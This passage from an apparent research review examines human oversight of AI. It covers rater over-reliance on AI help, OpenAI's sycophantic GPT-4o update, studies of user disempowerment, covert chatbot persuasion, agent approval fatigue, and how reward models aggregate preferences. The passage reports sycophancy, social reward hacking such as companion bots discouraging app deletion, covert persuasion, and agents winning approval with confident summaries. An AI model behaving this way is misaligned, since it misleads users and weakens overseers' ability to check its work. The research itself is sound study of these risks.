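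A perfect chooser is a generous standard, though, because part of the 12.7% must be luck that no real method could use. Several of the tasks offered only two answers. When the AI gets such a question wrong, a coin toss is right half the time, and the perfect chooser would pick the coin toss whenever it was right.

### What help did to people's corrections

Raters also received two kinds of AI help. In one, Sonnet gave its three most likely answers in random order, with a short reason for each. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts, filled in those where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the rater.

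| Help | All items | Items the AI got right | Items the AI got wrong | Perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | 76% → 84% | 36.7% → 20.6% | 78% → 72% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | 78% → 89% | 36.2% → 21.8% | 77% → 71% |

The first three columns of figures give the panels' accuracy without and with help. The last is calculated from them and shows the problem with the second kind of help. It raised people's overall accuracy by two points but made them less useful to a developer who already had the AI's answers, because people improved mostly by agreeing more often with answers the AI had right. They also made around 40% fewer corrections to the AI's wrong answers, and the developer could get those corrections only from people.

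Researchers call it over-reliance when people follow an AI's advice even though it is wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer, which would remove the reason for having a rater. To prevent this, Shi and colleagues hid Sonnet's confidence and shuffled its answers so that its top answer did not stand out. Even so, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another of its answers was right, raters who chose from the list found the right one only 11% of the time on questions about lying models and 16% of the time on questions about users' preferences. Help with subtasks often left people little to do. On one set of cultural questions, Gemini filled in every part in 86.5% of sessions.

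These figures don't prove that the help caused the decline. Shi and colleagues recruited for each condition separately, and their records do not show random assignment, so the conditions may have attracted different people. Some groups were also very small. For example, panels recognised 90% of dangerous plans without help and 81–85% with it, but only 11 people judged those plans unaided. On two of the eight sets of tasks, the AI could search the web when it answered alone but not when it was helping people, so some raters received worse advice than the AI's own score suggests. Still, the same pattern appeared with both models and both kinds of help, and it agrees with earlier experiments in which advice was most harmful where it was wrong.

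### Deciding whom to believe

To use people's corrections, a developer needs a rule for deciding when to prefer the person. Suppose the rule sends a share $s$ of the items to people, who are right on a fraction $h$ of them, while the AI would have been right on a fraction $a$. Then

$$\text{gain over the AI alone}=s\,(h-a)$$

The rule helps only if it can identify items that people judge more accurately than the AI does. The obvious way to find them is to use the AI's confidence and send the items it is unsure about to a person.

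Shi and colleagues tested rules of this kind in 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of help. On average, the combined answers were 0.3 points less accurate than the better single source. Even this result overstates how well the rules would work in practice, because for each combination the researchers counted whichever rule did best on the test items, which a developer could not know in advance. The main problem was that confidence only weakly indicates whether an answer is right. When one right answer and one wrong answer were picked at random, Sonnet was more confident in the right one about 73% of the time, and agreement within a human panel was higher for the right one about 64% of the time.

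In an earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found much the same with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The AI scored 68.9% and panels of raters scored 49.9%, with an opportunity of 8.9%. The best rule reached 69.3%, a gain of about four questions out of 952, and the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from zero. On the tasks about detecting deception, the AI's confidence predicted whether it was right no better than chance. People's errors differed more from the AI's on these tasks, where developers would most like a second opinion. In one set, people noticed attempts at social manipulation while the AI noticed technical threats.

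Xu and colleagues also tried showing raters the AI's two likeliest answers on questions where it was unsure. Raters' accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, slightly above the AI's own score. About two thirds of the improvement came on questions where the AI was right, and the gain on the others was small enough that it could be due to chance. Splitting the task into parts did not improve detection of deception, apparently because the AI split up the wrong task. Given a conversation about gardening, it produced subtasks about gardening and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. In Shi and colleagues' version, the AI had to state the purpose of the check first, but corrections still fell.

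### Evidence without a verdict

The most encouraging result comes from Google DeepMind. For *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time and a majority vote of raters 80.6%. But the fact-checker's confidence was informative. On the 280 sentences where it was least sure, it was right 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. Sending those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, as the formula predicts:

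$$\frac{280}{1918}\times(71.3\%-60.5\%)\approx1.6\text{ points}$$

The researchers then gave separate groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output to see which parts helped on these difficult sentences. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict did much better when the verdict was right but significantly worse when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Only the raters who saw just the search results and selected quotations did better where the fact-checker was right without doing worse where it was wrong. Their accuracy was 79% where it was right, compared with 71% for unaided raters, and 64% where it was wrong, compared with 61.5%.

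One group of raters saw two complete analyses arguing for opposite verdicts, in effect a debate with one turn each. The analyses made no difference, and the raters may have ignored them. Parrish and colleagues had also found no benefit from single-turn debate. Rahman and Carro's debaters had three turns each, so the chance to answer an opponent may matter, but the trials differ in too many other ways to be sure.

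When Jain and colleagues let the raters with evidence settle the difficult sentences by majority vote, the combined system reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% with unaided raters. But the unaided judgements came from the first round of the experiment, when raters were new to the task, and many of the people who saw the evidence may already have had practice. By a later round, unaided raters' average accuracy on the full set had risen from 75% to 83%, and combining their majority votes with the fact-checker's judgements gave 90.3%. Practice may therefore explain some of the two-point improvement.

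In that later round, evidence no longer helped the practised raters, and the full output with reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly worse than no help. A display that suits beginners can distract practised raters, so developers would have to keep testing their interfaces as their raters improve.

### Better interfaces, or less for people to add

These experiments can be read as showing that alignment researchers are missing research on interfaces and psychology. Jain and colleagues take this view, describing this kind of oversight as fundamentally a problem in human-computer interaction. The same fact-checker helped people, misled them or made no difference, depending on which parts of its output they saw. Shi and colleagues' results also support this view. Unaided panels corrected over a third of the AI's errors, while panels with help corrected about a fifth on the same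 items. Progress in AI can't explain that difference, because the AI's answers were the same in both cases. The researchers suggest showing evidence first, or asking for the rater's own judgement before showing any advice.

A less hopeful reading is that people add less each year as models improve, whatever the interface. People can at most correct all of the AI's errors, so the possible gain shrinks with the error rate. If an AI is right 95% of the time and people can still correct 36.7% of its mistakes, a perfect chooser gains 1.8 points, and real choosers have recovered only a small part of the available gain. Shi and colleagues had trouble finding tasks on which a test model scored below 70%, and they rejected candidates most often because the model already did too well. Their 12.7% figure therefore comes from tasks chosen because AI still often fails at them.

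Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to do better than either member alone when the person was the better judge, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. When analyzed separately, the studies from 2022 and 2023 did not show this average loss.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could question a language model outperformed both the model and unaided people. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. People in the experiment may have done well by giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's otherwise, which works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

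AI judges are improving as well. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. On Carro and colleagues' questions, most of the leading models tested were right at least 85% of the time before any debate, while people were close to guessing. Debate then helped some models but not others. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

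However, average accuracy is a poor measure of what an overseer contributes. All these experiments needed questions with known answers, and a developer who has the answers doesn't need raters. The human judge matters most where an AI is confidently wrong or several AIs share a mistake, and rules based on the AI's confidence would never send those cases to a person. The lower overlap between human and AI errors suggests that people can still catch some of these mistakes. Jain and colleagues also point out that nobody can be more accurate than people about what people prefer. An AI might learn to predict those preferences very well, but developers would need to keep asking people to check its predictions.

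The second reading is probably correct about routine factual checking, where the best fact-checker already beat a panel of raters by 7 points and its successors will be better. It does not explain why help made people worse at corrections they could make without it. Both readings also give too little weight to practice. Raters' unaided accuracy rose by about 8 points between the first and last rounds of Jain and colleagues' study, though weaker raters may have dropped out. By comparison, the best display added 4 points on the difficult sentences. To separate the two readings, researchers could give the same tasks to successive models and to trained raters randomly assigned to see evidence, a verdict or nothing. If unaided raters could make fewer corrections with each new model, no interface could restore the lost corrections.

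## What deployed assistants have shown

Conversations with a released assistant, unlike the questions in those experiments, have no answer key, so developers judge the assistant partly by whether users seem to like it. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that users had liked in tests, then withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update to GPT‑4o reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025. Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, staff were concerned enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI described the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then, on 2 May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

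The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

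Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.5 above a flattering one, while users' clicks score the flattering answer 1 point above the honest one. If clicks get a share $w$ of the total weight, the honest answer leads by

$$0.5(1-w)-w=0.5-1.5w$$

Raising $w$ from 0 to 0.2 leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.2. A second change of the same size raises $w$ to 0.4 and puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.1, so training favours flattery. OpenAI's accounts give no real weights or scores, and the company called its explanation an early assessment. Outsiders can't tell how much the clicks mattered compared with the other changes.

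Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test prompts, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the staff who test models by talking to them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. The company released the model because of the favourable results, despite the testers' unease, and later said this was the wrong decision.

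OpenAI then promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good, to add tests for sycophancy, to give hands-on testing more weight and to let some users try models early. It also planned to weight feedback towards users' long-term satisfaction. The accounts date from the week of the withdrawal, so they show what OpenAI intended, but not how later releases went.

### Why both camps can claim the case

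By the first question of the two-part test, this failure falls on the human side, because perfect knowledge of what people want would probably have prevented it. OpenAI would have known when a thumbs-up for reassurance differed from what the person would want on reflection. It could then have given the clicks less weight, and it would have interpreted the user trial differently.

The technical camp can reply that OpenAI already knew the relevant fact. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The test's second question, about a model that learns exactly what it is taught, has no single answer here because the data and the instructions conflicted. A model would have flattered people if it followed the clicks, but not if it followed the Model Spec. The same conflict arose with the models that cheated on coding tests.

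A misunderstanding of people explains the model's release better than a technical failure does. Training often produces flawed candidates, and the checks before release are supposed to catch them. The user trial correctly measured whether people liked the model, and they did. A larger trial would only have measured this more precisely. OpenAI's mistake was to treat people's liking the model as a sign that it was good for them. But once someone has identified a fault like this, testing for it is fairly ordinary engineering, and most of OpenAI's remedies were of that kind.

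### Conversations that may weaken users' judgement

The GPT-4o case covers a few days of one model. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader picture, analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Because a person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

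Claude models, rather than people, read the conversations to protect privacy. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest from "none" to "severe".

| Risk to the user | What a severe case looks like | Share of conversations with a severe risk | Share with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.076% | 0.048% |
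| Value judgements taken from the AI | The user says they trust only its ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Decisions handed to the AI | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs. Risk also varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

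Claude more often agreed with something the user already believed than invented a falsehood, which it rarely did. The user then asked for more confirmation and built on it. In some cases Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" based only on the user's account. Other users sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

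Sharma and colleagues also examined user ratings of such conversations, using a separate sample of over 500,000 that had been given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell below average only where there were signs, often including regret, that users had acted against their own values or judgement. One would expect this pattern if people can't tell that they have been misled. OpenAI had added the same kind of ratings to its training.

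Such clicks don't necessarily make a model worse, though. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated up to 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's reward models, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, to pick the best. Selecting answers this way hardly changed the share that were disempowering. On the test prompts, Anthropic's training signal therefore neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers from Claude.

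The grading is less precise than the reported figures make it look. Opus came within one severity level of a human rating more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A grader that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe cases. False alarms can also distort estimates of rare events. If the process wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for 0.05 of the 0.076 percentage points. The process probably missed some cases too, because the first model discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it.

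Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation and did not follow up with users. They could not know whether someone who had Claude write a difficult message to a sister was glad of it a month later or had lost touch with her. In the sample of user-rated conversations, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers could not tell whether this was because the models had changed, users had become more open about their troubles, or different people had started leaving ratings.

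### The values Claude expressed

An earlier Anthropic study, *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), looked at the assistant's side of the conversation. It sampled 700,000 Claude conversations from a week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended on judgement more than facts. Claude models then labelled every consideration that seemed to have guided an answer and identified 3,307 distinct values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23% of the conversations), professionalism (23%) and transparency (17%). Others depended on the subject, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in answers about disputed events.

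Claude supported the user's values in about 43% of the conversations, reframed them in 7% and resisted them in 5%. It tended to resist most strongly when users wanted something harmful or unethical. This is modest evidence that alignment is mainly a technical problem, since the values broadly match those Anthropic had trained for. The method also found a few rare values, such as "dominance" and "amorality", which helped the company identify possible cases of users getting round its safeguards.

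The study provides less evidence about whether Claude's support was good for people. In a fifth of the conversations where Claude supported a value the user had expressed, it expressed the same value itself. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this was proper responsiveness or sycophancy, and a label such as "authenticity" doesn't distinguish between them. They also acknowledge that Claude may be inclined to find helpfulness when it reads its own conversations. Human reviewers agreed with nearly 99% of the labels they checked, but the labels depended on what the model was asked. It found values that users had stated outright in 45% of conversations, but when it judged how Claude had responded to users' values, it found values to respond to in 64%.

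The two Anthropic studies are easy to reconcile. Claude can typically encourage healthy boundaries in relationship advice and still, in a small share of those conversations, tell someone to leave a partner it knows only from that person's complaints. Averages over thousands of values would not reveal those cases.

### The relationship between user and assistant

Using the same assistant for months might change a person in ways that can't be seen in any single conversation. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that alignment research should study the relationship as well as the model. People respond socially to any machine that gives social cues and seems to speak on its own behalf. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA, the simple chatbot he had built, was a program, yet she asked him to leave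 the room while she talked to it.

When assistants remember their users and act on their behalf, using them becomes more like a human relationship, because the assistants are harder to replace and earlier exchanges shape later ones. Kirk and colleagues think this relationship changes both what users want and how they judge the AI. If so, developers would be training the AI to satisfy wants that keep changing, using feedback that the AI had influenced. Carroll and colleagues had studied this problem in theory.

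The main danger they describe is "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to shape a person's preferences or perceptions. This earns the AI short-term reward, such as higher ratings or longer conversations, but harms the person's long-term wellbeing. Chatbots on Replika, a companion app, have tried to talk users out of deleting the app. Training for approval or engagement could produce such behaviour without anyone intending it.

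Kirk and colleagues set out three dilemmas. An assistant can give people what they want now or what helps them grow. It can help them decide, but with too much help the decision is no longer theirs. And it can relieve loneliness while making human company seem like too much trouble. Each of these conflicts is within one person, so polling more people would not resolve it.

The paper argues from older research into much simpler machines and from users' own stories. Recent trials give its argument mixed support. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people talked over five sessions with chatbots that either did or did not adapt to them. The personalised chatbots had no effect on people's general confidence in their own abilities, and people found them no friendlier, which counts a little against the idea that personalisation alone deepens the bond. But *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*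 (2026) reports that, in a trial where people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days, its emotional support shifted preferences even among people who had not chosen that support. Researchers who only asked users what they prefer would have taken the altered preference for the original one.

### Flattering advice

The clearest experimental evidence of harm concerns advice about other people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. If people approved of 40 actions in 100, the models would approve of about 60. The Decoder describes one case in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was wrong. The top-voted reply on Reddit explained that when there are no bins, you take your rubbish home. GPT-4o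 said it was not wrong, praised the intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. Even one exchange with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and to repair it. According to a 2025 preprint of the paper, participants still rated the sycophantic model's answers as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Its answers were also less likely to mention the other person or their perspective. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but if this caused the harm, developers could train an assistant to raise that perspective.

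These experiments measured people's intentions shortly after they read the advice, and people who intend to apologise don't always do it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a longer trial of 1,400 American adults, who either used no AI or had twelve conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, challenging or neutral one. The sycophantic AI had the effects named in the title.

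Agreement from an AI doesn't strengthen every belief. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told a chatbot to either strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. Arguing against a view reduced people's confidence in it for up to 21 days, but arguing for it had no detectable effect. Someone who asks whether they treated a friend badly may still be undecided, and so may be easier to reassure than someone with a settled opinion on immigration.

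### Eight weeks of covert argument

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company could push its users towards an opinion much more subtly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well this would work. The researchers built a chatbot, and 3,160 registered voters from three American states spent four weeks getting used to it.

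For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up without arousing suspicion. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

| Treatment | Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | Shift on a payment of \$1,500 a month, in percentage points |
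|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 (between −1.6 and 3.7) |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 (between 17 and 25) |

The 1-point estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It is so small partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to influence never saw it mentioned. Exposure was this low even after the researchers, worried about it, had added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page.

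But rarity explains only part of the gap. Being assigned to the covert chatbot raised the share of people who received one of its arguments by 51 percentage points, so the effect on each person who received one was roughly

$$\frac{0.034}{0.51}\approx 0.07$$

If covert arguments had been as persuasive as the open conversation, the overall effect would have been about 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18. The rarity of covert arguments therefore halved the effect, and their weakness reduced it by another factor of about five. The covert chatbot typically devoted 54 words per conversation to basic income, compared with 212 for the open one. The effect may also have faded, since it was larger (0.099) among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the day before the final survey, though that comparison was not randomised.

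Users of the covert chatbot found it slightly more biased than other users found theirs and were a little less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial deterrent, but it looks like a weak one, because these users trusted the chatbot about as much as the others did and sent about as many messages.

The researchers chose a topic on which opinions should be easy to shift, and paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, so a real campaign might achieve less. It might also achieve more, because a determined company could train a model to persuade instead of only adding an instruction, and its users would not think of themselves as study participants. Still, this is good evidence that the large effects in persuasion experiments don't carry over to ordinary use when the AI has to raise its argument without being asked.

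That obstacle doesn't apply to sycophantic advice. A person who asks whether they were wrong to shout at their brother has raised the subject, and the whole answer is about it, as in the open conversation. The harm still depends on how often such conversations happen and what each one does. Sharma and colleagues' figures roughly indicate how often they happen, and Cheng and colleagues' experiments indicate their effect, but neither team measured both in the same people.

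### Approving what an agent does

Users of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, have to supervise them. An agent may ask permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and a long task can produce many such requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that this arrangement makes people worse at supervising. Most requests are routine, so people stop paying attention to what they approve (approval fatigue). Meanwhile, the agent does the work that would have kept their skills up. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, observing that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when they have to step in.

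Mitchell and colleagues fear that training could make matters worse. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, an agent can learn to write confident summaries and oversimplified plans that a tired person will accept. Training GPT-4o on thumbs-up clicks had a similar flaw, but the consequences can be more serious with an agent, whose user may be approving a change to a live database.

Their position paper draws mostly on research into older kinds of automation, early studies of programmers and people's own reports. One study they cite found that experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its stated plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. There is also some evidence against the claim that overseeing AI wears down the overseer. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, raters who worked without help became more accurate over successive rounds. But checking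 facts was their whole job, whereas an agent's user is usually trying to get something else done.

Figures on how many requests people approve without reading are hard to find, and a high approval rate would not prove inattention. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a perfect overseer approves 99% and someone who reads nothing approves 100%. As a better measure, Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and checking whether people catch them. Employers could also track whether reviews get shorter while the work gets more complex, though the researchers warn that this is workplace surveillance.

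Their other remedies include having people record their own decision before they see the agent's, grouping related changes into one review, and rotating staff between supervised and unaided work. But early evidence suggests that people tend to dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI, so a company that judged such a feature by user ratings might well remove it.

The technical camp can object that better alignment will make most approvals unnecessary. By the two-part test this is correct, since a perfectly controlled agent would not take the harmful action. Until developers have that control, they are relying on approvals to catch the agent's mistakes. Technical work can also reduce the number of requests people have to read, by having software check whatever needs no judgement, but someone still has to decide which actions a user would want to be asked about.

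## Surveys of what people want from AI, and trials of public input

Users would disagree about which actions an agent should check with them, and about much else they want from an AI. If these differences are small, developers can train one assistant on everyone's judgements and expect it to suit nearly everyone, but if they are large, somebody has to decide how to combine their judgements.

### How far preferences differ

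Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Each person filled in a survey and then had six conversations with AI models. Two could be about anything, two were about something important to the person, and two were about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered each opening message, and the person rated every answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

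In the survey, most people agreed that accuracy, fluency and helpfulness mattered, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. Ratings for the importance of value alignment averaged only 54 and were spread widely on both sides. Rankings of the models depended on who was rating them. One small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall, and one from Mistral ranked seven places higher in Africa. People who asked almost the same question, such as whether God exists, still preferred different answers.

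In the American sample, even the most popular model beat three randomly chosen rivals only 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if people picked at random. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. That is probably right, but the 45% doesn't measure disagreement about values alone, because several models may have given similarly good answers.

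They also simulated small panels picking one model for everybody. Panels of 100 American men tended to pick models that served the rest of the population worse than the models mixed panels picked. Panels of 100 white Americans picked models that served the population well on average but left non-white people worse off.

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) ran a larger survey of 15,000 people, using nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers prepared 60 everyday requests, each with three answers that expressed different values. A grieving person, for example, might get an answer that draws on faith or one that says healing takes time. Each participant saw 20 requests and chose among the three answers and a standard one from a Llama model.

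Most of the requests concerned two differences found in surveys of values worldwide: traditional or religious values versus secular ones, and economic and physical security ("survival") versus individual autonomy ("self-expression"). In every country people's choices averaged near the middle, but a substantial number of people fell into each of the four combinations. When 21 AI models answered the same requests in English, almost all their scores fell into the secular, self-expressive combination. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models. The models leaned less strongly this way in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

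Some of the spread among people must be noise. Each participant saw about 14 requests on these two scales, so someone who chose at random could have scored high or low on either. The survey may exaggerate how much people differ. But random choices by participants can't explain why the models all lean the same way.

That lean affects training, because raters can choose only from the answers a model writes. On average, only 15% of sets of four answers generated in the usual way included a traditional answer, and 30% included a survival-minded one. Someone who wanted a religious answer would usually have had none to pick, and the data would record a preference among secular ones. Using answers from 21 models didn't solve the problem.

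Simply asking a single model for four answers that "represent diverse values" worked much better. When Zhang and colleagues did this, traditional answers appeared in 60% of sets and survival-minded ones in 53%. Fine-tuning on such sets could then move a model towards any of the four values, as judged by another AI. Even before fine-tuning, the models could produce answers reflecting these values, but they did not do so by default. This part of the problem is technical, although researchers found it by surveying people.

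The researchers used the same method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see where the raters disagree. HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, has one rater per prompt.

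### Whether people share enough values

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in 2022 that people who talk about aligning AI with "humans" overlook how deeply humans differ. Miller thinks alignment researchers usually picture either a single user or the whole of humanity, when many systems will serve groups whose members want different things. A household robot, for example, might have to answer to two parents, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's.

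Many values are also tied to religion, politics or culture. Miller warns that researchers who ignore such values could wrongly believe they had aligned an AI. They might see an AI that found a way to stop ageing as an obvious success, but people who believe death is natural and good might consider it evil.

The usual reply is that people agree about the worst outcomes. Almost nobody wants an AI that tortures or kills everyone, and until developers can rule that out, they have little reason to argue about finer points. Miller notes that some groups advocate human extinction, but accepts that most cultures agree on some things, such as that murder is worse than assault and assault is worse than theft.

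The reply works for preventing an AI takeover, where a few dissenters hardly matter, but it doesn't help developers decide how an assistant should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. People who agree that AI should not kill everyone can still disagree completely about what it should tell her.

Research on pluralistic alignment takes such lasting differences into account. One approach is to personalise the assistant, so that a religious user and a secular one get different words of comfort. This avoids combining their preferences, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that giving a model a user's profile made it more likely to agree with that user's mistakes. Personalisation also cannot settle what an assistant may do to other people, such as whether it may help one user mislead another. A developer needs a rule for combining many people's preferences into one decision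 on such questions.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Ordinary RLHF already contains such a rule, although developers may not realise it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when developers pool many people's comparisons and fit a single reward model to them, the model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's score under this rule is its average chance of beating another answer:

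$$\text{Borda}(a)=\text{average over the other answers } b \text{ of } P(a\text{ preferred to }b)$$

With three answers, this gives the same ranking as awarding two points for each person's first choice, one for their second and none for their last. Suppose 55 people rank the answers A, B, C, and 45 rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Points from the 55 | Points from the 45 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
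| A | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| B | 55 | 90 | 145 |
| C | 0 | 45 | 45 |

Answer A beats answer B by 55 votes to 45, and beats C by the same margin. But B wins the Borda count, because everyone ranks it first or second and 45 people rank A last. A reward model fitted to these comparisons would score B about 0.5 above A. It would predict that 63% of people prefer B to A, when only 45% do. Reinforcement learning would then train the assistant to give B.

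B may well be the better choice, since nobody dislikes it much. But without C, which is nobody's favourite, A would have won by 55 to 45. The narrow range of answers that Zhang and colleagues found could therefore change the winner as well as leave some views out.

People can also manipulate the count. If 36 of A's supporters pretended to like C better than B, B would drop to 109 points and A would win with 110. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that raters may have an incentive to do this, but they don't show that raters actually do it. Contractors paid by the hour probably have little reason to misreport their preferences, but an organised group of users rating a public chatbot might do so.

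Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. The paper describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps American students apply to college and can tell them about Pell Grants, which are aid for students on low incomes. If most users are well off, most will prefer other information, and training will make the chatbot mention the grants less. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit by reading about a grant they can't get, and 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant brings an average benefit of 3.2 points per user, but it loses 80% of the comparisons.

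Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Developers could ask people how strongly they feel, but counting intensity risks giving the most influence to the people with the most extreme views.

The proof assumes that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared and that the reward model can learn any set of scores. Real training only approximates these conditions, so its results tend toward the Borda count rather than matching it exactly.

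Developers can at least detect where a single score hides disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores, and tested them on the HH-RLHF dataset. Raters had judged half of the data for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, so the two halves resemble groups with different values. On prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. One of the new models, using a score near the bottom of each answer's range, did so 13% of the time and was only slightly less accurate on helpfulness. Scoring answers this way gives objectors something close to a veto, which suits dangerous requests but would be contentious for deciding what an assistant says about abortion.

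### Public votes on a chatbot's principles

Developers can also ask the public for rules directly. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of this by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. The trial used constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training with AI judges and written principles (the constitution).

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative of the country by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were unclear, offensive or irrelevant, leaving 275.

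Software then sorted the voters into two groups according to how they had voted. Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second:

$$\text{score}=P(\text{agree}\mid\text{group 1})\times P(\text{agree}\mid\text{group 2})$$

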